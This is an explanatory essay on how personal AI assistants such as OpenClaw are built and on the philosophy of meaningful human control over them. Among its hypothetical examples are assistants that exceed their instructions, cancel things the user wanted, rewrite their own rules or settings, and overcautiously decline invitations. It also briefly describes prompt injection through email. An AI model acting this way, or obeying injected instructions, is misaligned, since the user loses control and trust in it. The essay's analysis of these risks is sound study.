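# Human Control of Personal AI Systems, and Reliance on Their Guidance

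## What a personal AI system is and who decides each part of it

A personal AI system, or assistant, is an AI system that acts for or advises one person, usually with a memory, tools and access to that person's accounts. It might sort mail, book a trip, watch for a cheaper flat, or give an opinion on whether to take a job. Its builder is the person who sets it up for their own use. Building an assistant means choosing a model, writing instructions for it in ordinary language, deciding what it may remember, connecting it to services such as mail, a calendar or a bank, and deciding what it may do with them without asking. In late 2026, a builder rarely trains a model and doesn't need to write code. The builder is usually also the operator, the person who runs the assistant and directs its use day to day.

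Such assistants became common quickly. Meta's chief executive told analysts that more than 10 million people in the US and Canada had set up its agent, Muse, in the six weeks after its launch on 8 September 2026, and that a quarter of them used it daily (Osmonbekov, *Mark Zuckerberg says over 10 million people used Meta's Muse*, 2026). Regular use was lower, with some 3 million people giving Muse at least one prompt a week around the start of October, according to The Information's *Meta’s Muse Tops 3 Million Weekly Users*. On 2 December OpenAI opened its own assistants, Dots, to Plus subscribers worldwide, and promised help "before you ask" in *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*.

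Every assistant of this kind has two main parts, a model and agent software. The model is a program, trained on a great deal of text, that takes in text and produces text. The agent software is an ordinary program that feeds text to the model and carries out the actions specified in the model's output. With Muse or Dots, one company supplies both parts, and the builder states some preferences and grants access. With OpenClaw, an open-source agent program, the builder runs the software, picks a model from one of several developers and can open every file. OpenClaw is also easier to follow than Muse or Dots because it publishes how its parts work.

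### One wake-up, step by step

Take an invented builder, Ana, who has connected OpenClaw to her mail and calendar and otherwise kept its starting settings.

At half past nine, a scheduled wake-up, which is a timer in the agent software, starts the model without anyone typing anything. OpenClaw creates one such job at set-up, called the "Proactive check", and by default runs it every 30 minutes in the main conversation. Ana can change or delete the job. Hermes, another agent program, also has scheduled wake-ups. According to Nous Research's *Session Heartbeats (/heartbeat)*, the timed prompt enters the conversation as a normal user message, so the Hermes model receives it in the same form as something the person has typed.

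A model keeps nothing from one call to the next, so the software has to supply everything it needs as text each time. OpenClaw keeps that text in plain files. The starter file, OpenClaw's *AGENTS.md template*, holds working rules. SOUL.md covers personality and tone, and USER.md covers Ana's preferences. The memory files are MEMORY.md, for lasting facts and decisions, and a dated file of notes for each day. Bau Lab's *OpenClaw AI Agents*, a university laboratory's guide, describes these files as a scaffold that gives a model a persistent identity, memory and abilities without hard-coding any of them. All the supplied text has to fit into the context window, the maximum amount of text the model can process at once. Engineers measure the window in tokens, which are fragments of roughly four characters.

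The template lists things to check two to four times a day, including urgent unread mail and the next day or two of the calendar. The model requests the new messages, and the software fetches them and adds their text to the context window. One is from Ana's dentist's office, which wants to move Tuesday's appointment to Thursday.

The model now chooses what to do, and its instructions leave much to its judgment. The template lists anything the user asked for, including sending emails on their behalf, under "Do freely". It lists public or outbound actions that the user did not request under "Ask first". If Ana typed "sort out my appointments from now on" two weeks ago, she arguably requested a reply to the dentist. Under the template, the model should also stay silent between 23:00 and 08:00 unless something is urgent, and whenever the human is "clearly busy". Ana accepted this wording when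 she kept the file, but the model decides case by case which messages are urgent and when she is busy.

Suppose it chooses to reply. Because a model cannot send anything by itself, it outputs a tool call, a short structured request that names a tool (here the mail program) and supplies the inputs (an address and some text). The agent software checks the request against the assistant's permissions (what the settings and connected accounts allow it to do), then carries it out, refuses it, or asks Ana about it.

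Last, the model writes in the day's notes that the dentist appointment is confirmed for Thursday at ten. Under the template's rules, a scheduled job reviews recent notes every few days and moves lasting points into the permanent files. It phrases preferences as commands that begin with words such as "Always", "Never" or "Prefer". A month later, a few accepted appointments could have become "Prefer morning appointments", a command that Ana never wrote and that every later session loads.

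Ana's conversation meanwhile grows by up to 48 wake-ups a day. When it nears the limit of the context window, the software performs compaction, in which a model summarises the older messages and the assistant then works from the summary instead. According to OpenClaw's *Compaction*, compaction starts at 750,000 tokens in a window of a million, but the summarising request includes at most about 40,000 tokens of conversation. Half of that allowance goes to the newest of the messages being summarised, a quarter to the user's own older messages, each cut to 2,000 characters, and a tenth to the oldest messages. Samples from the other messages fill the rest. The summarising model therefore does not receive most of a very long history, though it does have the previous summary to build on.

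OpenClaw keeps the full transcript on disk and, before compacting, reminds the assistant to save important notes to its memory files. According to the documentation, these precautions can fall short. When a summary keeps failing its quality checks, older details and pending requests may drop out of the context, with a visible warning. If the summary times out, the software can continue without a new one, and no notice appears in the chat. An instruction such as "Never book anything on a Thursday" is therefore fairly safe if Ana puts it in USER.md, but if she only types it into the chat in October, it may be gone from the model's context by the time the dentist writes.

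### Instructions and enforced limits

The "Ask first" line in AGENTS.md is an instruction, a written request to the model that works only if the model follows it. An enforced limit is a restriction that program code or account permissions apply regardless of what the model outputs. An unofficial guide to OpenClaw, claw-stack, makes this distinction between two of Ana's files. AGENTS.md describes how the agent should behave, while the tool policy in the configuration file is a hard constraint. If the policy denies a tool, the assistant cannot call it, whatever AGENTS.md contains.

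OpenClaw offers a choice of three such limits for commands on the host computer: "deny" blocks every command, "allowlist" allows only those on a list, and "full" allows all of them. A separate setting determines whether the software asks a person first.

Enforced limits are dependable but blunt. If Ana denies the mail tool, the model cannot use it to send mail, even if it misreads something. But she cannot write a tool policy that means "agree to nothing I would regret". She can put that in an instruction, though there is no guarantee that the model will follow it. Builders who want a useful assistant therefore end up using both enforced limits and instructions, and OpenClaw advises them to keep hard enforcement for anything "whose blast radius you would not accept on a bad day".

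Where the limit is stored also matters. One rule in the template requires the assistant to inspect the existing state before changing configuration files or schedulers, which implies that it can change some of them. If an assistant has permission to rewrite the settings that restrict it, those settings are much more like instructions, because they restrain it only as long as it leaves them unchanged.

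### Who decides each part

Five parties influenced the reply to the dentist: the model developer, the agent software's author, Ana, the assistant, and the dentist's office.

| Part of the assistant | Who sets it at first | Who can change it later |
|---|---|---|
| General behaviour of the model | Model developer | Model developer; the builder only by switching models |
| Scheduled wake-up | Author of the agent software | Builder |
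| Instruction files | Author of the agent software, through a template | Builder and assistant |
| Memory files | Assistant | Assistant and builder |
| What compaction keeps | Author of the agent software, with the summarising model | Builder, in part, through settings |
| Permissions | Author of the agent software, through defaults; builder, by connecting accounts | Builder |
| Mail, web pages and documents | Outsiders | Outsiders |

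The model developer is the company or group that trained the model and set its general behaviour, such as how readily it acts without checking and what it refuses to do. Ana's instructions build on that behaviour. Ding, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Combodied Agents* that relatively few institutions develop and align general-purpose models, while the people who use them differ in culture, commitments and ideas of a good life. A builder who dislikes how one model makes trade-offs can pick another, but there are few to choose from.

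The software's author decides more than a newcomer might expect, because most builders leave most settings alone. In May 2026 OpenClaw by default let commands run without approval prompts when one trusted person operated the system, and described this as a deliberate choice about the user's experience. Its defaults are stricter for unknown senders. According to OpenClaw's *Security*, most chat channels reply to them with a pairing code and do not process the message, although an assistant with the messaging tool can by default send messages across different conversations and services. All of these defaults apply to Ana, who did not choose them.

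The company decides more of the system in consumer products. Ortiz (2026) reports in *Dots opens up* that Plus subscribers in the US can now buy things inside ChatGPT through a feature called Wallet, which requires their approval for a purchase. OpenAI built this approval step into the product. A company's design also reflects its interests. Meta, for example, plans to charge businesses a fee when Muse helps them complete a sale, and Osmonbekov observes that delegated shopping gives Meta more influence over which sellers people find.

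The assistant can also write some of its own instructions. Under OpenClaw's template, it may edit MEMORY.md freely during direct chats with its user, and when it has "learned a lesson" it should update AGENTS.md or the relevant skill (a file of procedures for a tool). AGENTS.md also holds the "Ask first" rule. Ana's assistant may thus have written in November some of the text that steers it in December, and unless she rereads the file, she has no particular reason to know which lines are hers.

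Outsiders can influence the assistant whenever it reads something they wrote. The dentist's email reaches the model as text in the same context window as Ana's rules, and a malicious sender could include an instruction to the model, such as to forward her recent mail. Engineers call this prompt injection. OpenClaw warns that it works even when only the builder can message the assistant, because web pages, attachments and emails can carry such instructions. It also warns that smaller or older models are markedly easier to steer.

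### Two questions

Whether the builder controls what the assistant does is a separate question from whether a person who follows an assistant's guidance still decides. The dentist episode raises only the question of control, which is roughly whether the assistant's behaviour responds to Ana's wishes. If the model had advised her to find a new dentist and she had done so, nobody could complain that the assistant had overstepped, but one could still ask whose decision it was.

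Public worry tends to focus on control. In The Straits Times' *Your own personal AI agent. What could possibly go wrong?* (2026), Roy Ka-Wei Lee writes that people can ignore a chatbot's poor recommendation, but an assistant that misunderstands them could disclose sensitive information before they notice. Hed Kovetz, a cybersecurity expert whom Megan Cerullo interviewed for CBS News' *Should you trust personal AI agents with your money and data?*, would like agents' help but won't give them access to his accounts, because others could exploit them or they could go beyond their instructions. Lee assumes that people can ignore advice, but they may not always be able to. Ding and colleagues are concerned that even an assistant that does its job well may speed up a decision while weakening the user's ability to judge its basis.

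Control over an assistant and control over one's own decisions can each exist without the other. A man might have an assistant that has read-only access to his accounts and has never exceeded it. Every morning it recommends what to spend, whom to call back and which job advertisement to answer, and he does as it recommends, having long ago stopped asking why. He could switch it off or rewrite its instructions at any moment, and it would comply. He has about as much control over the assistant as anyone could have, but it is doubtful how many of his decisions he makes himself.

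Suppose a woman's assistant ignores her rules. It answers letters she told it to leave, and last week it cancelled a subscription she wanted to keep. It also gives her career advice, but she finds the advice silly and never acts on it. She has poor control over the assistant, but she still decides for herself whether to take a job.

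## What control means and when human control is meaningful

The man who does whatever his assistant recommends can stop it at any moment, while the woman whose assistant cancelled her subscription can't get it to follow a rule. He clearly has more control over his assistant than she has over hers. It is harder to say what that control consists of, because people use the word for several relations between a person and a machine, and a builder can have one without the others.

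### Four kinds of control

Causal influence is the weakest notion of control. A person has it whenever their actions affect what the machine does. The dentist's office had it when its email led Ana's assistant to change her calendar, but nobody would say the office controlled the assistant. Ana's own influence may also fall short of control. For example, she might make a passing remark in October that the assistant acts on in December in a way she would never have guessed.

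A person who steers a machine corrects it continuously, as Ana does when she dictates a letter and changes each sentence as it appears. People get an assistant largely so they can stop doing this, which makes steering a poor standard for assistants in general.

A supervisor lets the machine act but can step in. Military writers classify systems by how closely a person supervises them, and Wood (2026), a philosopher who defends some uses of autonomous weapons, sets out their terms. A person "in the loop" takes a direct part in the decision. A person "on the loop" can override a system that otherwise runs by itself. Nobody can guide or override an "off-the-loop" system after launch. Ana's assistant might fit all three descriptions in one day if it waits for her approval before paying a bill, sorts newsletters while she watches, and answers the dentist while she is on a flight without a connection.

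People can also do much of the supervising in advance. *Principles and Framework for the Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control* (Calvert, 2025) lists three policies from the literature on weapons. Under "boxed autonomy", a person confines the system beforehand, as Ana does when she withholds the mail tool from her assistant. Under "denied autonomy", a person controls every critical event. Under "supervised autonomy", people watch throughout and intervene when they need to.

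A person controls a machine through reasons if its behaviour follows her reasons, so that it would act differently if she had reason to want something different. This doesn't depend on where she is or what she is watching. For example, a head of department with a good secretary may ignore her diary all week and still find on Friday that she had reason to attend every meeting in it. It would be odd to say that her diary was out of her control, even though she directed none of the scheduling and supervised very little of it.

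### The car with dual controls

The philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza distinguished between some of these relations in *Responsibility and Control* (1998), a book about the kind of control that moral responsibility requires. One of their examples is a driving-school car with two sets of controls. A learner turns the car to the right. The instructor is content with the turn and leaves his own controls alone, but if the learner had started to go any other way, he would have steered the car to the right himself.

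The learner has guidance control because she turns the wheel to go right, and the turn is her own doing. She lacks regulative control, which is the power to guide the car either one way or another, because the car would have gone right whatever she tried. A driver alone in an ordinary car has both kinds of control.

Fischer and Ravizza held that guidance control is enough for responsibility. Suppose the learner turned right to frighten a cyclist. People would blame her, and she could hardly excuse herself by saying the instructor would have made the same turn. Some philosophers answer that she did have an alternative, since she could at least have tried to go left. Fischer replied that such a slight alternative can't be what makes her responsible.

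Ana has less control over the assistant she built than a driving instructor has over a learner's car. Both have the means to stop what is happening, but the instructor is in the car watching the road, whereas Ana often learns what the assistant did some hours later. By then she can only decide whether to let it act again.

In some matters Ana is closer to the learner, because the model developer has trained the model to refuse certain requests. As long as she wants none of the things it refuses, the assistant does as she asks, and her wishes guide the result. If she did ask for one of them, the refusal would stop her, provided the training worked. So she can guide the assistant without being able to get what it refuses, at least from this assistant. The parallel isn't exact, because the instructor would force the car to the right, while a refusal only rules out one option.

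Both comparisons treat the assistant as a second driver. Someone could instead regard it as part of what Ana drives with, like the steering column. She might then have guidance control over a reply she never saw. The best-known philosophical account of meaningful human control depends on an idea like this.

### A phrase from the debate on weapons

The phrase "meaningful human control" comes from arguments about autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human intervention. According to Wood, Richard Moyes of the campaigning organisation Article 36 coined it in 2013 when he called on the British government to regulate such weapons. He included the word "meaningful" because some human control is nearly worthless. A soldier who presses a button by reflex whenever a light goes on is in the loop, but he has neither the information nor the options to decide anything.

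Roff and Moyes, in *Meaningful Human Control*, treat the word "meaningful" mainly as a sign that states still have to define the concept together. According to Project Ploughshares' *Meaningful human control and AI-enabled warfare*, they suggested that a definition should include five elements: predictable and reliable technology, transparent systems, accurate information for users, a chance for people to act in time, and mechanisms for accountability. Project Ploughshares also reports that several influential countries, particularly the United States, disliked the term because it could invite scrutiny of their armed forces.

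In November 2019, the parties to the UN convention on conventional weapons endorsed the principle that humans must remain responsible for decisions to use lethal force. Amoroso and Tamburrini observe in *Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Systems* that the consensus went no further. By 2025, the UN's expert group preferred the wording "context-appropriate human judgment and control". Wood thinks this was probably because some states found the older phrase, "meaningful human control", too political.

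The phrase had meanwhile spread to cars, surgical robots and smart homes. Kuilman's doctoral dissertation, *AI that Glitters is not Gold* (2025), applied it to personal AI assistants. Most of this work builds on one philosophical account.

### Why the account starts from guidance control

In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) tried to define "meaningful human control" precisely enough for engineers to design for it. They drew on the philosophy of free will, where people had argued for centuries about what kind of control someone needs to be responsible for their actions.

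Much of the philosophy of free will does not help explain responsible control. Libertarians about free will (unrelated to political libertarians) believe that people are responsible through a special power that ordinary causes do not determine. If responsibility depends on a power that only humans have, it seems to disappear whenever a human hands a decision to a machine. Sceptics hold that nobody is ever responsible, so on their view there is no responsible control to describe. Older compatibilists such as Hobbes and Hume required only that a person's actions be caused by her own desires and character. This requirement is too weak, because someone with agoraphobia who stays indoors while a person in the street needs help meets it by acting on her own motive, even though she may see perfectly well that she ought to go out.

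Fischer and Ravizza's theory requires more than inner causes for control, but it does not require a special power. They say a person has guidance control over an action if the process that led to it, which they call the mechanism, meets two conditions. First, the mechanism must be moderately responsive to reasons. This means that in a good range of circumstances, a person acting from it would recognise strong reasons for or against the action and act on them. A phobia does not meet this condition. Second, the mechanism must be the person's own, in the sense that she has taken responsibility for it. She sees that her decisions have effects and that others may fairly react to her because of them. Someone who decides an important matter by tossing a coin has taken responsibility for that way of deciding, so she can't blame the coin afterwards. Someone acting after brainwashing has not made the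 mechanism her own, even if she reasons sensibly.

Fischer and Ravizza's theory doesn't require a person to be able to do otherwise, or to be near the controls. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven extend it to machines by counting an autonomous system as part of the mechanism through which people act, much as some philosophers of mind argue that thinking extends beyond the brain into the tools people use. They then ask what would make that larger mechanism responsive to reasons and someone's own. They take no position on whether Fischer and Ravizza are right about free will, and use the theory because it describes control in terms that a designer can aim for.

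### The tracking condition

The first condition requires that a system be demonstrably and verifiably "responsive to the human moral reasons relevant in the circumstances", however many devices and layers of software lie between the person and the final effect. The authors call this tracking, a term they took from Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge.

Nozick was trying to explain why a true and well-supported belief can fall short of knowledge. Suppose you watch Federer approach victory in a Wimbledon final, go out for coffee, come back to see him serve for the match, and switch off. In fact rain had interrupted play, and the BBC was showing last year's final. Play resumes, and Federer wins this year's too. You believe he is champion, he is, and you had good grounds, but you don't know it. Nozick's diagnosis uses two conditional statements about a person S and a proposition P:

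- If P were false, S would not believe P.
- If P were true, S would believe P.

The tennis belief fails the first condition, because you would have believed that Federer won even if he had lost. A belief that meets both conditions changes with the truth, as a thermometer's reading changes with the temperature.

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven require a system to track both the relevant facts and people's reasons. Tracking the facts means, for example, reporting children near a target when there are children and not otherwise. Tracking people's reasons means that the system would behave differently if those reasons were different. On their account, a system need not be perfect at either. It can work with probabilities, and it is up to people to set a reasonable threshold for each purpose.

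Good results don't prove tracking. One image classifier sorted new photographs of wolves and huskies correctly, but it was using the snow in the background, which appeared in most of the wolf pictures. It would have labelled a husky in the snow as a wolf. An assistant could likewise give good results through months of ordinary use without tracking.

### The tracing condition

The second condition concerns people. Among those who design, program, operate or deploy the system there must be at least one person who

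- understands, or is in a position to understand, what the system can do and what effects its use may have, and
- understands, or is in a position to understand, that others may have legitimate moral reactions towards them because of what the system does and the role they occupy.

One person has to satisfy both parts at once.

The name comes from cases in which responsibility is traced back to an earlier moment. A drunk driver may be unable to control the car when the accident happens, but he is responsible for it because he chose to drink knowing that he would drive. Van den Hoven had made the related point that pilots should check before takeoff whether the aircraft's systems will let them do what they may have to do. A pilot who skips the check and is then locked into a system that prevents him from avoiding a collision may be responsible for the collision. But he can't check everything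 himself and relies on engineers, inspectors and mechanics, so if one of them failed, responsibility may be traced back to that person. Designers have a duty not to make the user's check impossible or unduly difficult.

A person can meet both conditions without operating the system at the moment it acts. Tracking depends on how the system would respond to reasons and facts, and tracing depends on what somebody understood when they built it or set it going. Some critics of autonomous weapons, including Peter Asaro, had insisted that a human must make a decision close in time to each attack. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven disagreed, but they also rejected the view that a commander keeps control just by following the official targeting procedure. A commander who overestimates the weapon, or doesn't see its actions as his own, fails the tracing condition even if he follows the procedure.

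Tracking and tracing are each necessary for meaningful human control, but meeting both conditions doesn't make a system good. A commander who wants an unlawful attack might deliberately use a weapon that can't comply with the laws of war. On this account, both conditions hold in that case, and he is plainly culpable.

### One dinner invitation

Suppose Ana told her AI assistant in March that evenings are for family. In June, a former colleague, Tomas, invites her to dinner on a Wednesday. The assistant politely declines while she is in a meeting, and she finds out at six o'clock.

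A single refusal doesn't show whether the assistant tracks Ana's reasons. She made the remark because her children are at home in the evenings and she wanted to be with them. The test is whether the assistant would have accepted, or at least asked her, if the calendar had shown the children away at camp, if Tomas had invited the whole family, or if Ana had since mentioned that she missed her friends. If so, its refusal tracks her reason and the facts that bear on it. The tracing condition is met if Ana connected her mail account knowing that the assistant would answer invitations, has a fair idea of how it uses old remarks, and realises that Tomas may be disappointed in her rather than in the software. If all this is true, both conditions are met even though Ana did nothing on the day the assistant refused.

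Suppose the invitation comes from Ana's brother instead. When the assistant reviewed its notes in April, it turned her remark into "Never accept evening invitations", so it declines dinner with him even though she keeps her evenings free for family. It would have sent the same refusal if her house had been empty. The tracking condition fails because the assistant, like the wolf classifier, responds to a feature that usually accompanies the one that matters, in this case the hour. The tracing condition is still met, because Ana knows that her assistant condenses remarks into blunt rules, could have read the notes, and accepts that her brother has a complaint against her.

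The verdict would be less clear if Ana had read the rule and kept it because she preferred an occasional mistake to more email. The case would then resemble the commander's, because the assistant would be responding to one of her reasons.

Tracing can fail on its own. Suppose a consumer assistant handles Ana's invitations very well. It declines Tomas, would have accepted the brother, and would have asked her about anyone in between. Until last month it only drafted replies, but an update now lets it send them. Nobody told Ana, and nothing in the app shows the change. The engineers know what the update does, but they assume that the company has told its users and that each reply is therefore the user's own responsibility. Ana knows that people will hold her to messages sent in her name, but she has no way of knowing that the assistant sends them. Each party has half of the understanding that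 tracing requires. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe the same pattern among programmers and military commanders, and identify it as a responsibility gap, in which no person seems to meet the conditions for being responsible.

The two authors evidently mean something stricter by "in a position to understand" than the wording suggests. They count the programmers in their own case as failing the condition because the programmers don't feel responsible for how others use the machine. The wording also permits a looser reading, on which engineers need only be able to understand that people could blame them, but then tracing would hardly ever fail.

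### Near and distant reasons

Ana has several reasons that bear on that Wednesday, including "Evenings are for family". She may intend to leave work at five. That intention may be part of a plan to keep her evenings free until her daughter's exams are over, and the plan may come from valuing being a parent who is around. In later work, Giulio Mecacci and Santoni de Sio arranged such reasons on a "proximity scale", with present intentions at the near end and plans, values and norms further off. Calvert explains that near reasons bear on how a system carries out a strategy, and distant ones on why it has that strategy. The scale can also include different people's reasons, such as a driver's intentions, which are near the car, and society's norms, which influence it from further away.

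The scale makes it possible to write rules for conflicts between reasons. Kozlovski (2025), in *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control*, discusses a simple rule that Mecacci and Santoni de Sio proposed for automated cars. The car should act on a near reason only if it doesn't conflict with a more distant one, and among the near reasons that pass this test, it should act on the nearest. In their example, Lucy wants to drive herself home, so the car hands her the wheel. A few minutes later, its sensors detect an obstruction and find that she isn't slowing down. The car takes back control because safety is the more distant reason.

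This rule works well for Lucy but badly for Ana. Suppose Ana types "say yes to Tomas" at four o'clock. Her instruction is as near as a reason can be, but it conflicts with a value she expressed in March, so an assistant that followed the rule would refuse her. Yet people often make exceptions to their values without giving them up, and a present instruction is usually the best evidence that someone is making one. The rule is better suited to cases where the distant reason protects someone's life than to those where it concerns how a person prefers to spend an evening.

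### Four properties to design for

Tracking and tracing are still too abstract to serve as a specification. To make them more concrete, Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues (2022), in *Meaningful human control*, proposed four properties that a team can work on during design. They developed these through structured brainstorming among engineers, computer scientists, philosophers and designers, and illustrated them with automated cars and automated hiring. They argue for the properties but report no experiment on whether systems that have them are under better control. Kuilman later restated the properties for personal assistants.

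The first is an explicit "moral operational design domain". Car makers already specify the roads and weather in which an automated car can operate, and Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues add the situations in which it ought to operate. Ana's assistant can answer any message in her inbox, but she might decide that it ought to answer routine invitations and leave condolences and quarrels to her. Kuilman's version requires that the user know what the assistant should do and avoid. He points out that for a general-purpose assistant, nobody has settled who draws these boundaries or how large the domain is. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues concede that the moral boundaries will stay blurred, and want people rather than machines to decide when to cross them.

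Second, the person and the system need compatible representations of the task, the situation and each other's limits. A car may crash if the driver believes the car is driving but it was set up on the assumption that the driver is. An employer and a hiring algorithm may define "teamwork" differently. Ana and her assistant need to agree on whether a brother counts as family. For assistants, Kuilman says the user should be able to follow a course of action and ask about it.

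The third property concerns ability and authority. A person's responsibility should not exceed their authority to control the system, and their authority should not exceed their ability:

responsibility ≤ authority ≤ ability

Final authority is therefore not enough. A manager who signs off on a hiring system's recommendations without assessing the candidates has full authority over the decisions but little ability to control them. Ana has full authority over a refusal that she discovers at six, but she may be unable to change what happens that evening if Tomas has already made other plans.

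Last, there should be explicit links between what the system does and the decisions of people who are aware of their responsibility, which in practice means keeping records. Ana could then see that the refusal to her brother came from a line written in April, and that the line came from her own remark in March. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues acknowledge that the proposal goes further than the original tracing condition, which someone could meet by having the right understanding without leaving any record of it. But without a record, nobody could inspect the link.

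A builder can also improve tracking by changing what the system has to deal with. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven give the example of a car that can't interact safely with cyclists. Engineers can make it more sensitive, or planners can give it a separate lane. Ana could likewise send only her work mail to the assistant, so it never has to recognise her brother.

### Whose reasons count

The tracking condition requires a system to follow human reasons, but Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven deliberately left open whose reasons. A self-driving car should obey traffic law even when its passenger is in a hurry, and it can be under meaningful human control because it tracks the legislators' reasons. The consequence is less welcome for a personal assistant. Kuilman imagines an assistant that leaves flights out of someone's travel options because other people's preferences outweigh that person's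 wish to arrive quickly. Such an assistant may be under meaningful human control without being under its user's control. The same would be true of a shopping assistant that tracked the commercial reasons of the company behind it.

Even when the reasons are the builder's, tracking could follow either motivating or normative reasons. A motivating reason is one a person acts on, and a normative reason is one that actually counts in favour of an action. If Ana stays at home because she believes her children are there, but they are at camp, she has a motivating reason to stay and no normative one. Kozlovski describes Herman Veluwenkamp's argument that tracking should follow normative reasons. The idea of guidance control seems to support this argument. Someone driven by an addiction acts on their own motive, but lacks guidance control because the good reasons against the action make no difference.

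Kozlovski answers with the example of a gambler who tells his automated car to take him to a casino, where he plans to gamble away his child's college fund. His reasons for going are very poor, but it is doubtful that the car should refuse, and if it did, few people would say it was under his control. But if he told it to drive over a neighbour's flower bed, a refusal would seem proper. One possible reply is that designers could use the moral operational design domain to exclude the passenger's choice of destination from what the car weighs, and include what it may drive over. Similarly, an assistant would leave Ana's choice of company to her, but would be held to reasons such as honesty in what it tells Tomas. This reply works only to the extent that someone has drawn the boundary sensibly, and the tracking condition doesn't provide a way to do that.

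Veluwenkamp also distinguishes agent-relative reasons, which belong to a particular person, from agent-neutral ones, which apply to everyone. Ana has a reason to be with her children because they are hers. If the only reason were that company makes people happier, it would apply equally to her, her employer and the engineers. Under a moral theory that recognises only neutral reasons, such as classical utilitarianism, everyone would have the same reasons, so tracking could never show whose control a system was under. A defender of the account can reply that tracing is already meant to identify the responsible person, and that tracking need only establish that the system responds to the right considerations.

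Another question is which version of Ana the assistant should follow. Kuilman contrasts a copy of a user's current desires with an idealised version of the user, who has more time and knowledge. An assistant that follows the idealised Ana may choose better, but she will find its choices harder to understand and so harder to correct. One that follows her current desires is easier to understand, but it may keep her in poor routines or miss changes in her preferences.

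Wood doubts that a system must track the relevant human reasons to be under human control. He imagines an office thermostat that senses how warm he feels and adjusts the heating to match. One day he wears a thick sweater, so the thermostat lowers the temperature, although a colleague with a medical condition is about to visit and may fall ill in the cold. The thermostat hasn't responded to his moral reason to keep the room warm. Wood maintains that it is still under his control and that he just forgot about his colleague. One could answer that the only reasons relevant to a thermostat are those about its user's comfort, and that it tracks these well. But then whether a system counts as under control depends heavily on which reasons people consider relevant, and an assistant with access to someone's mail and bank account has far more reasons to respond to than a thermostat does.

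### When reasons don't settle the matter

Kozlovski argues that a person's reasons often don't point to one action, although tracking seems to assume that they do. He borrows an example from the philosopher Joseph Raz, in which someone must choose between a career in law and one as a clarinettist. Neither career need be better, but it would be strange to insist that they are exactly equal in value, so that the person might as well toss a coin. The person's reasons make both choices sensible but don't settle which one to make.

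Ana's choice on Wednesday could be like this. Tomas is in town for one night, her daughter would like help with revision, and a reasonable person could choose either. The assistant cannot work out what she has most reason to do, however closely it attends to her reasons. It could get an answer by scoring each reason, but it would have to invent a unit for comparing friendship with revision. Kozlovski gives the example of an officer who must respond to a mutiny over unpaid wages, and finds it absurd to think that a calculation could reveal the one best response.

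Tracing also becomes harder if a person is supposed to understand the system's choice by learning its reasons. Kozlovski imagines a meal planner that picks a banana over a pear and explains that the banana is creamy. That is a reason to pick the banana, but it doesn't explain why creaminess should outweigh the pear's sweetness. If neither fruit is better, there may be nothing further to explain. This is harmless with fruit, but a doctor who has to justify giving an organ to one patient rather than another needs to know what trade-off the system made.

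Kozlovski sketches several possible solutions and leaves their development to future research. Designers could define the standard more precisely, for example by specifying what counts as "a good evening", though the choice of definition would be arbitrary. They could have the system make no recommendation in such cases, which would limit its usefulness if the cases are common. Or they could draw on Ruth Chang's view that when options are "on a par", a person can create a new reason to choose one by committing to it.

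Chang's idea fits the dinner example well. Ana's remark in March may have been a commitment of this kind, made because nothing else settled how she should divide her time. If so, the assistant acts on a reason Ana created when it declines Tomas's invitation. It has no such reason when two goods conflict in a way she has never considered, and if it chooses anyway, it decides a question that only her own commitment could have settled. Asking her is more practical for an assistant than for a car, because dinner invitations can usually wait an hour.

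### One phrase, several ideas

A further criticism is that "meaningful human control" can mean several different things. Wood cites an analysis by Robbins that takes the three words separately. "Meaningful" may describe the control, which then has to be effective, or the human, who has to be competent for the task. It may also refer to what is meaningful in life, over which people should keep control. "Human" may even describe the manner of control, in which case a machine could qualify with nobody involved if it decided as a considerate person would.

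These readings conflict. If control requires a person to make a decision close to the moment of action, then Ana's assistant was not under human control when it answered Tomas, however well it answered. Under the tracking and tracing conditions, it was. Wood complains that some versions of the requirement for weapons implicitly ban any fully autonomous use. The phrase "meaningful human control" is of little help to someone choosing settings if it can permit or forbid the same reply to an invitation, depending on how it is read.

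Wood answers that the debate has a common core, the relation between people and what their machines do, and that the other readings are peripheral. Roff and Moyes could add that they left the term open on purpose, to give states something to negotiate over. That openness is reasonable in a diplomatic phrase but harder to defend in a design requirement. Calvert, who wants engineers to use the concept, complains that interpretations have been diverging and offers common principles to bring them together.

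Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's account avoids part of the criticism because it states its conditions. Tracing requires some person to understand the system and their own responsibility for it, so a machine that merely decides in a human way does not qualify. The account is harder to reconcile with the reading of "meaningful" that concerns what is meaningful in life. Ana's assistant could meet both conditions for every invitation it answers, while she gradually leaves it to work out which evenings are worth keeping free.

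## Whether building an assistant gives control over what it does

Ask Ana whether she controls her assistant, and she will probably answer that of course she does, because she built it. Her reasoning might go like this:

1. I chose the assistant's instructions and powers.
2. What it does follows from those instructions and powers.
3. I can change them whenever I like.
4. So I control what it does.

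The word "follows" in step 2 is ambiguous. It may mean only that her choices help to cause what the assistant does. Step 2 is then almost certainly true, but it gives little support to step 4. A woman throwing dice helps to cause the number that comes up, and she can throw differently next time, yet she doesn't control the number. "Follows" may also mean that someone who knew the instructions and powers could predict, at least roughly, what the assistant would do. The argument is then a good one, since a person who knows what each setting leads to, and can change the settings, can get the behaviour she wants. But on this reading step 2 is a claim about how assistants actually behave, and it could be false.

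### What the builder did not choose

Ana writes her instructions for a model that someone else trained. If it is one of OpenAI's, the company's public Model Spec, updated on 29 October 2026, describes how it should behave. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* says that models need good judgment for situations their instructions don't address. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), OpenAI sets boundaries and trains its models to respect them. Developers, who build products on the model, direct their applications within those boundaries, and users direct the model's work subject to both. Ana, who runs OpenClaw herself, is probably both a developer and a user, while someone who sets up Dots is only a user.

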